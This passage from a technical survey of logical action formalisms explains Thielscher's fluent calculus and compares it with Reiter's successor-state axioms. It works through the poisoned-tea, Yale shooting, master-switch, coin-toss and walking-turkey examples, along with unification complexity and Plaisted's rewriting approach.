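The first is a one-way implication. It guarantees that the two people are alive but leaves open what else is true. The shortcut replaced Holds(f, S0) with an equivalent list, and there is no longer such a list. The proof has to go back to applying (16) separately to Alive(Nephew), Alive(Aunt) and Poisoned(Tea). In Thielscher's words, one is then "in no way better off" than with one axiom per fluent.

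The list lacks an entry for "whatever else is true". Thielscher maintains that no first-order formula can supply one. A new predicate would in fact do it, if we wrote

Holds(f, S0) ↔ f = Alive(Nephew) ∨ f = Alive(Aunt) ∨ Rest(f)

and added only that Rest(Poisoned(Tea)) is false. His own solution is to carry reification further, so that an ordinary variable can stand for all the unlisted facts at once.

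### Whole states as terms

The second stage of reification turns "and" into a function, written ◦. The term Alive(Nephew) ◦ Poisoned(Milk) stands for the two facts taken together, and the constant ∅ stands for no facts at all. Three axioms make the order and grouping of the facts irrelevant and allow ∅ to be dropped:

(x ◦ y) ◦ z = x ◦ (y ◦ z)

x ◦ y = y ◦ x

x ◦ ∅ = x

Together they go by the name AC1, for associativity, commutativity and a unit element.

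The function State(s) gives the state in situation s.

Holds is now an abbreviation for an equation:

(19) Holds(f, s) means ∃z [State(s) = f ◦ z]

A fluent is true in s if the state in s consists of that fluent and some remainder z, which may be ∅. With ∀ for "for all", the evidence about S0 becomes:

(20) ∃z [State(S0) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt) ◦ z ∧ ∀z′ (z ≠ Poisoned(Tea) ◦ z′)]

The nephew and the aunt are alive, and z stands for any other facts. The second part means that Poisoned(Tea) is not part of z. Poisoned(Milk) may or may not be.

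AC1 can show that two states are equal but not that they are different, and a detective who wants to use the tea's harmlessness needs both. Thielscher therefore adds the extended unique names assumption, EUNA. Under EUNA, two terms are different if no values for their variables make them identical up to order, grouping and ∅. If there are such values, the terms are equal only for those values. For example,

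Alive(x) ◦ Alive(y) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt)

has two solutions. Either x is the nephew and y the aunt, or the other way round, and EUNA implies that one of these must be the case. The search for values that make two terms equal is called unification.

EUNA also applies to the names of people and things. If the axioms contained a constant Murderer, EUNA would imply Murderer ≠ Nephew because the names are different, even if the nephew were the murderer. *The Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 2000) replaced EUNA with axioms that allow two names for one object, so that a delivery robot can know that Alice's office is room 402.

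### Updating a partly known state

Each action in the puzzle has two state update axioms, one for when it changes something and one for when it does not. For mixing, let s′ be the situation after the action, Do(Mix(p, x, y), s):

(21) Holds(Poisoned(x), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Poisoned(y), s) → State(s′) = State(s) ◦ Poisoned(y)

(22) Holds(Poisoned(y), s) ∨ ¬Holds(Poisoned(x), s) → State(s′) = State(s)

For drinking, let s′ be Do(Drink(p, x), s):

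(23) Holds(Alive(p), s) ∧ Holds(Poisoned(x), s) → State(s′) ◦ Alive(p) = State(s)

(24) ¬Holds(Poisoned(x), s) ∨ ¬Holds(Alive(p), s) → State(s′) = State(s)

Nobody knows whether the milk was poisoned, so the proof considers both cases. Suppose first that it was. The tea was harmless in S0, so (21) applies to the mixing. Replacing State(S0) with the term from (20) gives:

State(S1) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt) ◦ z ◦ Poisoned(Tea)

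The aunt is alive in S1 and the tea is poisoned, so (23) applies to the drinking:

State(S2) ◦ Alive(Aunt) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt) ◦ z ◦ Poisoned(Tea)

Cancelling Alive(Aunt) on both sides leaves:

State(S2) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ z ◦ Poisoned(Tea)

The aunt is dead. Now suppose that the milk was harmless. Then (22) gives State(S1) = State(S0), so the tea is still harmless, and (24) gives State(S2) = State(S1). Therefore:

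State(S2) = Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt) ◦ z

In this case the aunt is alive. The diagnosis was that she is dead, so the milk was poisoned. Regression gives the same result.

Alive(Nephew) appears in every line of this proof without needing a separate step. The same is true of everything in z, including facts that the axioms never mention by name. If z contains the fact that the curtains are drawn, they are still drawn in S2. Knowledge of what is false also carries over. Poisoned(Tea) was not part of z at the start, so in the second case we know the tea is still harmless in S2.

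### Taking a fluent away

Axiom (23) removes Alive(p) by describing the new state as the one that gives the old state when Alive(p) is added, just as x + 1 = 5 determines x, so it needs no subtraction operation. Someone who knows the state after a fatal drink can also recover the state before it by adding Alive(p).

For this to work, ◦ has to differ from "and" in one respect. "The aunt is alive and the aunt is alive" means no more than "the aunt is alive". A function with this property, x ◦ x = x, is idempotent. If ◦ were idempotent, the equation

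State(S2) ◦ Alive(Aunt) = State(S1)

would have an unwanted solution in which State(S2) still contains Alive(Aunt), since a second copy would make no difference. The aunt could drink the poison and live.

In the 1999 version, therefore, two copies of a fluent are not the same as one. This creates another problem, because if State(S1) contained Alive(Aunt) twice, removing one copy would leave the other. One more axiom prevents that by forbidding duplicates in the state of any situation:

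(25) State(s) = x ◦ x ◦ z → x = ∅

Because of these two rules, the conditions of the update axioms need care. The condition for dying in (23) must include being alive beforehand, which made no difference in the successor-state axiom for Alive. Without this requirement, if a dead person p drank poison, the new state together with Alive(p) would have to equal an old state that does not contain Alive(p). No state satisfies that equation, so the axioms would contradict each other. Similarly, (21) must require that y is not yet poisoned, since otherwise it would add a second copy of Poisoned(y) and violate (25).

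In *Introduction To The Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher exempts resources from the ban on duplicates so that a state can count identical copies. In his example, a workshop has three identical wheels and at least two axles that fit them. Assembling a chassis uses up two wheels and an axle. The axioms imply that the workshop can build one chassis but not a second, because removing two wheels from Wheel ◦ Wheel ◦ Wheel leaves only one.

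### States as sets

Distinguishing one copy of a fact from two goes against the idea of ◦ as a form of "and", and Thielscher later gave it up. The axioms in the 2000 report make ◦ idempotent, so that it behaves like the union of sets, with ∅ as the empty set. A further axiom, decomposition, states that if f is true in f₁ ◦ z, then f is either f₁ itself or true in z. Removal now needs its own definition, in which Holds applies directly to a state:

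(26) z − f = z′ means ¬Holds(f, z′) ∧ [z′ ◦ f = z ∨ z′ = z]

The first condition rules out the aunt's survival directly. The part in square brackets covers two cases. If f was in z, adding f to z′ gives z, and if it was not, z′ is the same as z.

This makes the axioms for the tea simpler. When x is poisoned, the updates are:

State(Do(Mix(p, x, y), s)) = State(s) ◦ Poisoned(y)

State(Do(Drink(p, x), s)) = State(s) − Alive(p)

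It no longer matters whether y was already poisoned or p already dead, because adding a fluent that is present or removing one that is absent leaves the state unchanged. The delivery robot example in the 2000 report relies on this, because its axiom for opening a door removes Closed(door) whether or not the door was closed.

Thielscher proves that, if no fluent is both added and removed, these updates make every added fluent true and every removed fluent false, and leave all other fluents unchanged. By interpreting each state as the set of fluents that are true in it, he also shows that the axioms about states never contradict a self-consistent description of a state, even one in which infinitely many fluents are true.

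*FLUX*, Thielscher's paper on the agent programming language of that name, uses a slightly different set of axioms, which he dates to 2001. Idempotence is no longer an axiom, but it follows from the others. By decomposition, any fluent true in z ◦ z is true in z. Conversely, if a fluent f is true in z, then z is f together with some remainder, so f is also true in z ◦ z. The two states thus contain the same fluents, and another axiom makes states with the same fluents equal. A second-order axiom guarantees a state for every combination of fluents.

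The order of operations also changed. The 2000 report adds fluents before removing any, so a fluent on both lists ends up false. *FLUX* removes fluents first, so such a fluent ends up true, as it would in Reiter's axiom (9) if γ+ and γ− both held.

Sets make one step of the proof harder. In the 1999 version, we could cancel Alive(Aunt) on both sides of an equation. With sets, Alive(Aunt) ◦ z = Alive(Aunt) ◦ z′ does not imply z = z′, since z might contain Alive(Aunt) and z′ might not. We can safely cancel the fluent only if neither z nor z′ contains it. When the delivery robot in the 2000 report moves from one door to another, Thielscher has to prove this for the fluent that places the robot at the old door before he can cancel that fluent.

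### What one update saves

Thielscher presents state update axioms as a solution to both the representational and the inferential frame problem. The axioms specify only the effects of actions, and a single instance relates the entire state before an action to the entire state after it. Inferring that k unchanged facts still hold after n actions therefore takes n instances instead of k · n.

His *Introduction To The Fluent Calculus* illustrates this with a planning problem. There are n blocks, each standing on another block, and the plan moves each to a new place of its own. A proof that verifies the plan with successor-state axioms must track n blocks through n moves, which takes n² axiom instances. It must also show before each move that nothing is on the block or its destination, which takes another n(n − 1). For ten blocks, the total is 190 instances, compared with ten of the update axiom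 for moving a block.

The tea puzzle is too short to benefit from state update axioms. Regression replaced three fluents, and only one of the replacements, carrying Alive(Aunt) back through the mixing, involved a fluent that had not changed. The fluent calculus required two updates in each of two cases, or four axiom instances in all, as well as solving equations.

Thielscher concedes that if a proof needs every fluent only in the situation where it is given or produced, no fluent has to be carried from one situation to another, and EUNA merely adds to the computation. He leaves open which kinds of problem would gain, and by how much. *Towards State Update Axioms* (Thielscher 1998), an earlier version of the argument, is less careful. It describes the inferential problem as having to carry each property through each intermediate situation. Regression never does that, since it follows only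 the fluents that a question depends on.

*Ontology-based Representation and Reasoning on Process Models* (2014) repeats the claim that the fluent calculus addresses both aspects of the frame problem, and uses a specialised form of state update axioms to describe the steps of business processes. It does not measure the saving. Counting axiom instances would not measure it either, because each update may involve an equation between states with hundreds of fluents, and the computation required depends on how hard that equation is to solve.

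### Solving equations between states

Many of these equations are easy to solve. To find out whether Alive(Aunt) is true in a known state, a program looks through the fluents until it finds Alive(Aunt), and the other fluents form the remainder z. If the question is who is alive, there may be several answers. In the partly known state Alive(Nephew) ◦ Alive(Aunt) ◦ z, the fluent Alive(x) can match the nephew, the aunt or someone whose Alive fluent is in z.

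In general, however, the lack of order makes the search slow. Matching is the special case of unification in which only one of the two terms has variables. *Complexity of matching problems* (1987) showed that matching with an associative and commutative function is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method for finding even one match is known. *Non-linear Associative-Commutative Many-to-One Pattern Matching with Sequence Variables* (2017) points out that there may also be exponentially many matches. A state of n different fluents can be divided into two parts x ◦ y in 2ⁿ ways, which is more than a million for 20 fluents.

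Matching can be hard even with few variables. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Associative and Commutative Unification* (2013) proves a hardness result which implies that the exponential cost probably cannot be confined to the number of variables. But if no variable occurs more than once in a term, both matching and unification take only polynomial time. The equations in the tea puzzle meet this condition, since z and the unknown next state each occur once.

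More unknowns can even make it easier to decide whether a solution exists. In *Unification in the Datastructure Multisets*, Büttner (1985) considered collections in which the number of copies of each element matters, as it does in the 1999 calculus. The problem is NP-complete if one term has no variables, but if both terms have variables, it can be decided efficiently by computing a greatest common divisor.

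The later calculus, in which ◦ behaves like set union, calls for set unification. Dovier, Pontelli and Rossi show in *Set Unification* that deciding whether a single equation has a solution takes linear time if the sets contain only simple constants and variables, but is NP-complete if they can contain compound elements with variables, such as the fluent Poisoned(x). They illustrate the difficulty by encoding graph colouring as a single equation. It represents each edge as a pair of unknown colours and requires all these pairs to belong to the set of permitted pairs, so any solution gives neighbours different colours.

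Idempotence also increases the number of solutions. Dovier and colleagues divide a set of two constants among three unknown parts and find 49 ways to do it. Each constant can be in any one, two or all three parts, which gives seven possibilities per constant. If copies count, each constant must go into exactly one part, so there are only nine ways.

A program can reduce the search by postponing some choices. Avenhaus, Denzinger and Hoffmann (1992), in *Efficient AC1-Matching using Constraints*, found that straightforward algorithms for AC1 create many points where they may have to backtrack. Their algorithm postpones parts of the problem and records constraints on the solutions in the meantime. Thielscher likewise relies on constraint solving, and on the restricted form of the equations that updates produce. The solver in FLUX is designed to miss some valid conclusions to stay fast.

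Successor-state axioms also involve equations. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (Plaisted, 2020) points out that converting them to a theorem prover's standard input form produces clauses that mix fluents with equations between actions, such as a = Mix(p, y, x). Many provers handle such clauses badly, and the number of clauses grows with the number of actions that affect a fluent. However, these equations compare single actions, so they do not require searching through unordered collections.

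Plaisted's own method also treats states as terms, but it can give each fluent a fixed position. A row of n switches becomes f(x₁, …, xₙ), where each argument is "on" or "off". If each rule had to rewrite a complete state, n · 2ⁿ rules would be needed, or 10,240 for ten switches. If rules can rewrite part of a term, two are enough: one replaces "off" with "on", and the other replaces "on" with "off". The other switches keep their settings because the rule changes only one argument, and there is no need to search over different orders. But the terms for states in his system contain no variables, so every switch must have a known setting, and nothing corresponds to the z that stood for the unknown facts about the milk.

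## The Yale shooting scenario: conditional effects and the number of axioms

Each action in the tea puzzle has one possible effect, so two update axioms cover it, one for when the effect occurs and one for when it does not. A gunshot can have two effects, killing the target and emptying the gun, so its update axioms have to cover the combinations. Hanks and McDermott presented the example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986) to argue against solving the frame problem by assuming that as little as possible changes. They revised the paper as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The example is named after their university, Yale.

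### The gun that unloads itself

Fred is alive in S0. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and shoots Fred. The situations after these actions are:

S1 = Do(Load, S0), S2 = Do(Wait, S1), S3 = Do(Shoot, S2)

John McCarthy had proposed a general axiom stating that a fluent stays true unless something is abnormal. Ab(f, a, s) means that the action a is an exception for the fluent f in situation s. If we write "not alive" for "dead", the four axioms of Hanks and McDermott are:

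(27) Holds(Alive, S0)

(28) Holds(Loaded, Do(Load, s))

(29) Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Alive, Do(Shoot, s))

(30) Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Do(a, s))

These axioms do not limit the number of exceptions. McCarthy's method, circumscription, therefore allows only interpretations with a minimal set of exceptions, meaning that no smaller set contained in it would satisfy the axioms.

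Working forward in time gives the intended interpretation, in which Fred survives the loading, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills him. The only exception is Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2).

Working backward gives a different result. Suppose nothing is abnormal about the shot, so Fred survives. By axiom (29), the gun was not loaded in S2. By axiom (28), it was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. The only exception is now Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1).

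Each interpretation has one exception along this history, and neither set of exceptions contains the other, so circumscription keeps both. A conclusion must be true in both, so we can conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead in S3.

The backward argument depends on reading axiom (29) in reverse, from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun. Classical logic permits this because an implication is equivalent to its contrapositive. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that STRIPS effect rules work in one direction only. If the rule "a loaded gun makes Fred dead" were equivalent to its contrapositive, shooting a living person would unload the gun.

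Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic, in which a rule applies if its conclusion is consistent with everything else, and in a logic that McDermott had helped to develop. They considered Yoav Shoham's proposal to prefer interpretations where exceptions occur as late as possible. This selects the outcome in which Fred dies, because the shot comes after the wait. But they objected that the preference for late exceptions then determines the conclusion, and the logic merely records it. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, Shoham's approach also gives poor results on other examples.

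The scenario did not refute every use of defaults. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, notes that the version in default logic still minimised Ab and never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem in 1980. By 2001, programmers had used Reiter's default in a system for planning Space Shuttle manoeuvres when some components had failed. Programs of this kind state effects as one-way rules, so they cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun became unloaded.

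### Completeness without minimisation

Successor-state axioms and state update axioms avoid the problem because they do not compare interpretations at all. If shooting also empties the gun, the successor-state axioms are:

(31) Loaded(Do(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ [Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Shoot]

(32) Alive(Do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

Put Wait for a in (31). Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so the axiom reduces to Loaded(Do(Wait, s)) ↔ Loaded(s). The gun therefore stays loaded during the wait in every interpretation of the axioms, and Fred's death follows by ordinary deduction. In the fluent calculus, the axiom for waiting is:

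State(Do(Wait, s)) = State(s)

If Loaded is part of the state before the wait, it is part of the state afterwards.

In both calculi, the designer makes the completeness assumption while writing the axioms, so an unexpected observation can contradict them. Suppose we learn that Fred is alive in S3. Under circumscription, we discard the interpretation in which he dies and conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait. But axioms (31) and (32) already imply his death, so adding the observation makes the theory inconsistent. To explain his survival, the designer would have to add an action such as Unload and allow for the possibility that someone performed it unseen. In *KR & R*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list the absence of such hidden actions among the limitations of the basic situation calculus.

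### From two effect axioms to three update axioms

Thielscher gives a mechanical procedure for turning effect axioms into state update axioms, and uses shooting to illustrate it. In his version, Shoot(x, y) means shooting at animal y with gun x, and the fluent Dead(y) replaces Alive. The action has two effect axioms:

(33) Loaded(x, s) → Dead(y, Do(Shoot(x, y), s))

(34) ¬Loaded(x, Do(Shoot(x, y), s))

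The procedure begins by strengthening the condition of each effect so that it applies only when it changes something. An animal can become dead only if it was not dead before, and a gun can become unloaded only if it was loaded. The update axioms for the tea needed the same precaution. Let K be the condition for killing the animal and U the condition for unloading the gun:

K: Holds(Loaded(x), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Dead(y), s)

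U: Holds(Loaded(x), s)

The procedure then writes one update axiom for every combination of effects. Its condition is that the effects in the combination occur and the others do not. With s′ for Do(Shoot(x, y), s), the four axioms are:

| Effects | Condition | New state |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¬K ∧ ¬U | State(s′) = State(s) |
| Unloading only | ¬K ∧ U | State(s′) ◦ Loaded(x) = State(s) |
| Death only | K ∧ ¬U | State(s′) = State(s) ◦ Dead(y) |
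| Both | K ∧ U | State(s′) ◦ Loaded(x) = State(s) ◦ Dead(y) |

Death without unloading is impossible, because K requires a loaded gun and ¬U an unloaded one. That axiom can never apply, so we can drop it. The conditions of the other three simplify:

(35) ¬Holds(Loaded(x), s) → State(s′) = State(s)

(36) Holds(Loaded(x), s) ∧ Holds(Dead(y), s) → State(s′) ◦ Loaded(x) = State(s)

(37) Holds(Loaded(x), s) ∧ ¬Holds(Dead(y), s) → State(s′) ◦ Loaded(x) = State(s) ◦ Dead(y)

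Firing an unloaded gun changes nothing. Firing a loaded gun at a dead animal only unloads the gun, while firing it at a live animal also kills the animal.

Suppose that the gun is still loaded after the wait and the turkey is alive. The state is then Loaded(Gun) ◦ z, where z does not contain Dead(Turkey). Axiom (37) gives:

State(S3) ◦ Loaded(Gun) = Loaded(Gun) ◦ z ◦ Dead(Turkey)

Cancelling Loaded(Gun) leaves State(S3) = z ◦ Dead(Turkey). Applying the same procedure to the effect axioms for mixing and drinking produces the four update axioms of the tea puzzle.

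### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

Thielscher proves that the update axioms produced in this way agree with Reiter's successor-state axioms. In every interpretation that satisfies the update axioms and the general axioms about states, a fluent is true after an action exactly when axiom (9) makes it true, with γ+ and γ− read off from the effect axioms.

The theorem covers deterministic actions with finitely many effect axioms and no indirect effects. It excludes open effects, so an effect axiom may mention only objects that the action's arguments name. The effect axioms must also be consistent, meaning that an action never makes the same fluent both true and false.

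Thielscher states this last condition more strictly than the proof requires. Suppose that Go(x, y) takes a robot from room x to room y, making At(y) true and At(x) false. His formula would rule this action out because it compares effects only by the name of the fluent, At. The proof requires only that an action not make the same fluent, such as At(Office), both true and false. An axiom for Go would therefore need the condition that x and y are different rooms.

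The proof relies on the procedure combining the conditions so that each assignment of truth values to them matches exactly one update axiom. Exactly one axiom therefore applies in any situation. If the action makes a fluent true, the equation adds the fluent and does not remove it. If the action makes it false, the equation removes it, and no copy remains because axiom (25) forbids duplicates. If the action does not change it, the equation neither adds nor removes it, so the fluent is in the new state exactly when it was in the old one.

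### How many axioms each calculus needs

The two sets of axioms can differ in length even though they give the same answers. Each fluent has one successor-state axiom, and each effect axiom adds one alternative to one of these, so their total length grows linearly with the number of fluents and effect axioms. A single axiom can still be long if many actions affect its fluent. If 1,000 different actions could unload the gun, the axiom for Loaded would have to list them all.

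The number of update axioms grows with the number of effects per action. Suppose that a shot from a loaded gun also wakes the neighbours. In the situation calculus, the designer adds one axiom for the new fluent Awake and leaves (31) and (32) unchanged. The procedure for update axioms now combines three effects, which gives eight axioms. Three of them have contradictory conditions, because they include a death or an awakening but no unloading, so five remain, compared with three before.

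Adding a new action has the opposite consequence. If the designer adds Unload, the fluent calculus needs new axioms for that action only, while in the situation calculus the designer has to change the existing axiom for Loaded.

In general, n effects have 2ⁿ combinations. Thielscher acknowledges that there can be exponentially more update axioms than effect axioms. He considers this "perfectly acceptable" as long as actions have very few effects compared with the total number of fluents. In support, he quotes Judea Pearl's description of everyday actions as "local surgeries" on a world of many independent mechanisms. Schubert's argument for short closure axioms relied on a different regularity, that few actions change any given fluent.

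The comparison with the total number of fluents does not settle the matter. In a building described by 10,000 fluents, an action with ten effects changes at most 0.1 percent of them, but ten effects can still require 1,024 axioms. Take a master switch with the action Press, which can turn on ten lamps. The fluents On₁ to On₁₀ record which lamps are on, and no lamp ever goes off. The number of axioms depends on when pressing works and on which version of the fluent calculus we use:

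| When Press turns a lamp on | Successor-state axioms | Update axioms, 1999 | Update axioms, states as sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 1,024 | 1 |
| If a shared fuse is intact | 11 | 1,024 | 2 |
| If that lamp is connected | 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The successor-state axioms include one for the fuse in the second row and one for each lamp's connection in the third. The update axioms cover only Press.

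In the 1999 version, the number of axioms grows exponentially even when effects have no conditions. Each lamp may already be on, so the strengthened conditions distinguish every combination of lamps that are on and off. If states are sets, the conditions do not need strengthening, and two axioms are enough for the shot that kills, empties the gun and wakes the neighbours, one for a loaded gun and one for an unloaded gun.

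Treating states as sets does not help when each lamp has its own connection, because any combination of lamps may be connected. With 20 lamps there would be 1,048,576 axioms. If the agent knows which lamps are connected, it needs only one axiom for each press, although it still has to store and search the rest. If it does not know, a proof that treats every case separately uses all of them. Regression takes much less computation for a question about one lamp, because lamp 3, for example, is on after the press if and only if it was already on or was connected, whatever the state of the others.

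A small number of effects therefore keeps the axioms manageable only if the number is small for each action. In the later calculus, manageability depends on how many of the effects' conditions can vary independently.

### Shorter update axioms

Thielscher's *A Unifying Action Calculus* uses one update axiom per action, with an alternative for each case. Press then has one axiom instead of 1,024, but that axiom has 1,024 alternatives. The paper also gives a shorter form, similar to Khalil's axiom (15), that lists each conditional effect once and so has ten alternatives for Press. This form no longer relates whole states by an equation, so it has the same weakness as Khalil's when the initial facts are incomplete.

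We can keep the equation and still avoid the exponential length by giving each possible effect its own variable. With states as sets, the axiom for ten lamps with separate connections is:

(38) State(Do(Press, s)) = State(s) ◦ p₁ ◦ … ◦ p₁₀

For each lamp i, two conditions determine pᵢ:

Holds(Connectedᵢ, s) → pᵢ = Onᵢ

¬Holds(Connectedᵢ, s) → pᵢ = ∅

If lamp i is connected, pᵢ adds Onᵢ; otherwise it adds nothing. One equation and 20 short conditions replace 1,024 axioms. Thielscher's general definition permits this because an update axiom may contain any formula that relates the old state to the new one, and he uses a similar device for open effects. The exponential length comes from a procedure that writes out every combination, which the fluent calculus does not require.

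With the shorter axiom, an agent that does not know which lamps are connected still has p₁ to p₁₀ as unknowns in its description of the new state, and a later question may require it to consider different cases. But the agent can postpone that work until such a question arises, and answering a question about lamp 3 requires only p₃ and the old state.

### Successor-state axioms in a theorem prover

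Plaisted's objection to successor-state axioms concerns their length as well as their equations, since thousands or millions of actions may affect one fluent. The shooting scenario shows both problems on a small scale. In the form that many provers require, axiom (31) becomes four clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or":

(39) ¬Loaded(Do(a, s)) ∨ a = Load ∨ Loaded(s)

(40) ¬Loaded(Do(a, s)) ∨ a = Load ∨ a ≠ Shoot

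(41) a ≠ Load ∨ Loaded(Do(a, s))

(42) ¬Loaded(s) ∨ a = Shoot ∨ Loaded(Do(a, s))

Clause (42) means that a loaded gun stays loaded unless the action is Shoot. To apply it to Wait, a prover has to show that Wait and Shoot are different actions. This requires the unique names axioms, one for each pair of actions, so 1,000 actions need 499,500 axioms. Plaisted also requires an axiom listing every possible action, which would have 1,000 alternatives.

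Together, the clauses can also be much longer than the original axiom. If p actions make a fluent true and m make it false, all without conditions, a direct translation gives p + m + 2 clauses, and m + 1 of them each contain the whole list of p actions. With 100 actions of each kind, the translation has 202 clauses and 10,604 literals.

Much of this length is avoidable. Because Shoot and Load are different actions, substituting Shoot for a in clause (40) reduces it to ¬Loaded(Do(Shoot, s)), the effect axiom for unloading. Clause (41) likewise reduces to the effect axiom for loading. The other two clauses are the explanation closure axioms. If the prover simplifies the larger example in the same way, the example shrinks from 10,604 entries to 404. The two closure clauses still have 102 entries each, almost all of them equations between actions, so the part of the objection about equations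 remains.

The objection applies to provers that receive the axioms with a variable for the action. Regression always replaces this variable with a specific action, so it can decide equations such as Wait = Shoot before passing anything to a prover. It also does not need the list of all actions.

Plaisted offers his rewriting rules as an alternative. Although he does not treat the shooting scenario, they can represent it compactly. Let f(g, t) be a state in which g is "loaded" or "empty" and t is "alive" or "dead". One rule covers a shot with a loaded gun:

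f(loaded, t) → f(empty, dead)

The variable t stands for either condition of the turkey, so this rule covers the cases in both (36) and (37). There are no equations between actions and no closure axioms.

Effects that depend on other parts of the term need more rules. Plaisted extends his row of n switches with an indicator that is true exactly when all of them are on. Turning a switch off always makes the indicator false, which takes n rules. For turning a switch on, he uses one kind of rule when some other switch is off and another when all the others are on. The total is n(n + 1) rules, or 110 for ten switches, whereas two rules were enough without the indicator. He suggests leaving the indicator out of the term and computing it from the switches, or attaching the condition to the rule as a constraint.

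The master switch causes the same difficulty here. If each lamp has a fixed position in the term and its own connection, one press may have to change any combination of lamps in a single step. Rules without added constraints would need a separate case for each of the 1,024 combinations of connections.

Plaisted uses the rules mainly for planning in domains where every action can be undone. A procedure called completion derives further rules, which rewrite both the starting state and the goal to a common form. Following the rewrites of the starting state forward and then those of the goal backward gives a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the shortest plan for moving n disks from one peg to another has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but completing the rules takes a number of rewriting steps that grows only with n². The resulting plan may contain detours, such as moving all the disks to one peg before moving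 them to their destination. The method does not cover shooting, because no action in the scenario brings the turkey back to life.

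## The tossed coin and the walking turkey: uncertain and indirect effects

Every action so far has had a definite result, and its axioms have listed all its effects. The result of a coin toss is uncertain. Shooting a walking turkey dead also stops it walking, although the axioms for shooting list only the death and the empty gun. Both examples extend the earlier domains only slightly, but each requires new machinery in both calculi.

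### Two outcomes for one toss

Let Heads(x) mean that coin x shows heads, and let s′ be Do(Toss(x), s). Thielscher describes the toss with two disjunctive state update axioms:

(43) ¬Holds(Heads(x), s) → [State(s′) = State(s) ◦ Heads(x) ∨ State(s′) = State(s)]

(44) Holds(Heads(x), s) → [State(s′) ◦ Heads(x) = State(s) ∨ State(s′) = State(s)]

Tossing a coin may turn it over or leave it as it is, whether it shows heads or tails beforehand. The rest of the state stays the same in either case.

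The number of possible outcomes doubles with each coin an agent tosses, reaching 1,048,576 for twenty coins. When states are represented as sets, the technique in axiom (38) avoids listing them all. Each toss removes Heads(x) from the state and adds an unknown p, which is either Heads(x) or ∅, so twenty unknowns describe the result.

An outcome can also be vague. In his 2000 report, Thielscher has a robot move towards the point (x, y). The update axiom states only that the robot arrives at some point (x′, y′) within distance ς of its target, which allows infinitely many results.

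A successor-state axiom cannot leave the outcome open in this way. For the action Toss(x), it reduces to

Heads(x, Do(Toss(x), s)) ↔ Φ(x, s)

where Φ is a formula about the situation before the toss. In any interpretation Φ is either true or false in s, and its value settles how the coin lands. If Φ is always true, every toss gives heads. If Φ is a hidden fluent whose value nobody knows, the outcome is unknown but still fixed in advance, and if no action changes the hidden fluent, a second toss must land like the first.

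Dropping the axiom for tosses would let the coin land either way, but regression would have nothing to replace Heads with. Dropping the axiom would also fail for effects that depend on each other. In another example from the 2000 report, a robot asks Alice for access to the next room, and she either tells it the key code or opens the door. If the axioms left both fluents unconstrained, she might do neither. The disjunctive axiom rules that out, so the robot can plan to ask, send the command to open the door and then enter. Without that command, the plan fails if Alice only gives the code.

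### Causes in the situation calculus

Lin (1996), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, keeps the situation calculus but specifies what an action causes instead of what is true after it. The approach builds on a predicate from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*: Caused(p, v, s) means that something causes the proposition p to have the truth value v in s. For the coin, this gives:

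(45) Caused(Heads(x), true, Do(Toss(x), s)) ∨ Caused(Heads(x), false, Do(Toss(x), s))

Under the general axioms, a fluent has whatever truth value it is caused to have. Lin then minimises Caused, so that nothing has a cause unless the axioms require one, and afterwards adds that every fluent without a cause keeps its value. The toss has two minimal sets of causes, one for heads and one for tails, so both outcomes remain possible.

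The Yale shooting scenario was a problem because minimizing change produced two minimal sets of changes. Lin avoids this by determining what is caused before assuming that everything else persists. No axiom gives waiting an effect, so the gun stays loaded.

Lin showed that regression still works for certain classes of such actions. *Reasoning by Regression* identifies three problems in Lin's approach and uses Edsger Dijkstra's weakest liberal precondition, which is the condition before an action under which every possible outcome has the desired property. No condition guarantees heads, so "heads" regresses through a toss to a contradiction, as does "tails". But "heads or tails" is certain, so regressing the two parts separately and joining the results with "or" would wrongly give a contradiction. "Not" can't be handled separately either, because tails isn't guaranteed just because heads isn't.

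A more recent version of the situation calculus, which De Giacomo and Lespérance proposed in 2021, restores the ordinary successor-state axiom by making the environment's reaction an argument of the action. Toss(x, Up) and Toss(x, Down) are then different actions:

(46) Heads(x, Do(a, s)) ↔ a = Toss(x, Up) ∨ [Heads(x, s) ∧ a ≠ Toss(x, Down)]

The agent chooses to toss, and the environment chooses the action's second argument. In an example from Lespérance (2024), a forward action moves an agent one or two positions along a track, so two forward actions from position 0 lead to position 2, 3 or 4. Each history now has a definite result, and regression works as before. However, a plan has to succeed for every combination of the environment's reactions, and n tosses have 2ⁿ combinations. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* applies regression in this setting to what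 an agent knows about the causes of an event.

### Why the turkey's constraint needs a direction

For the turkey, add the fluent Walking(y) and the constraint that whatever walks is not dead:

(47) Holds(Walking(y), s) → ¬Holds(Dead(y), s)

Suppose the gun is loaded in S0 and the turkey is alive and walking. Axiom (37) for shooting removes Loaded(Gun), adds Dead(Turkey) and keeps everything else, including Walking(Turkey). The resulting state violates the constraint, so the axioms contradict each other. The ramification problem is the task of deriving effects that follow from such general laws.

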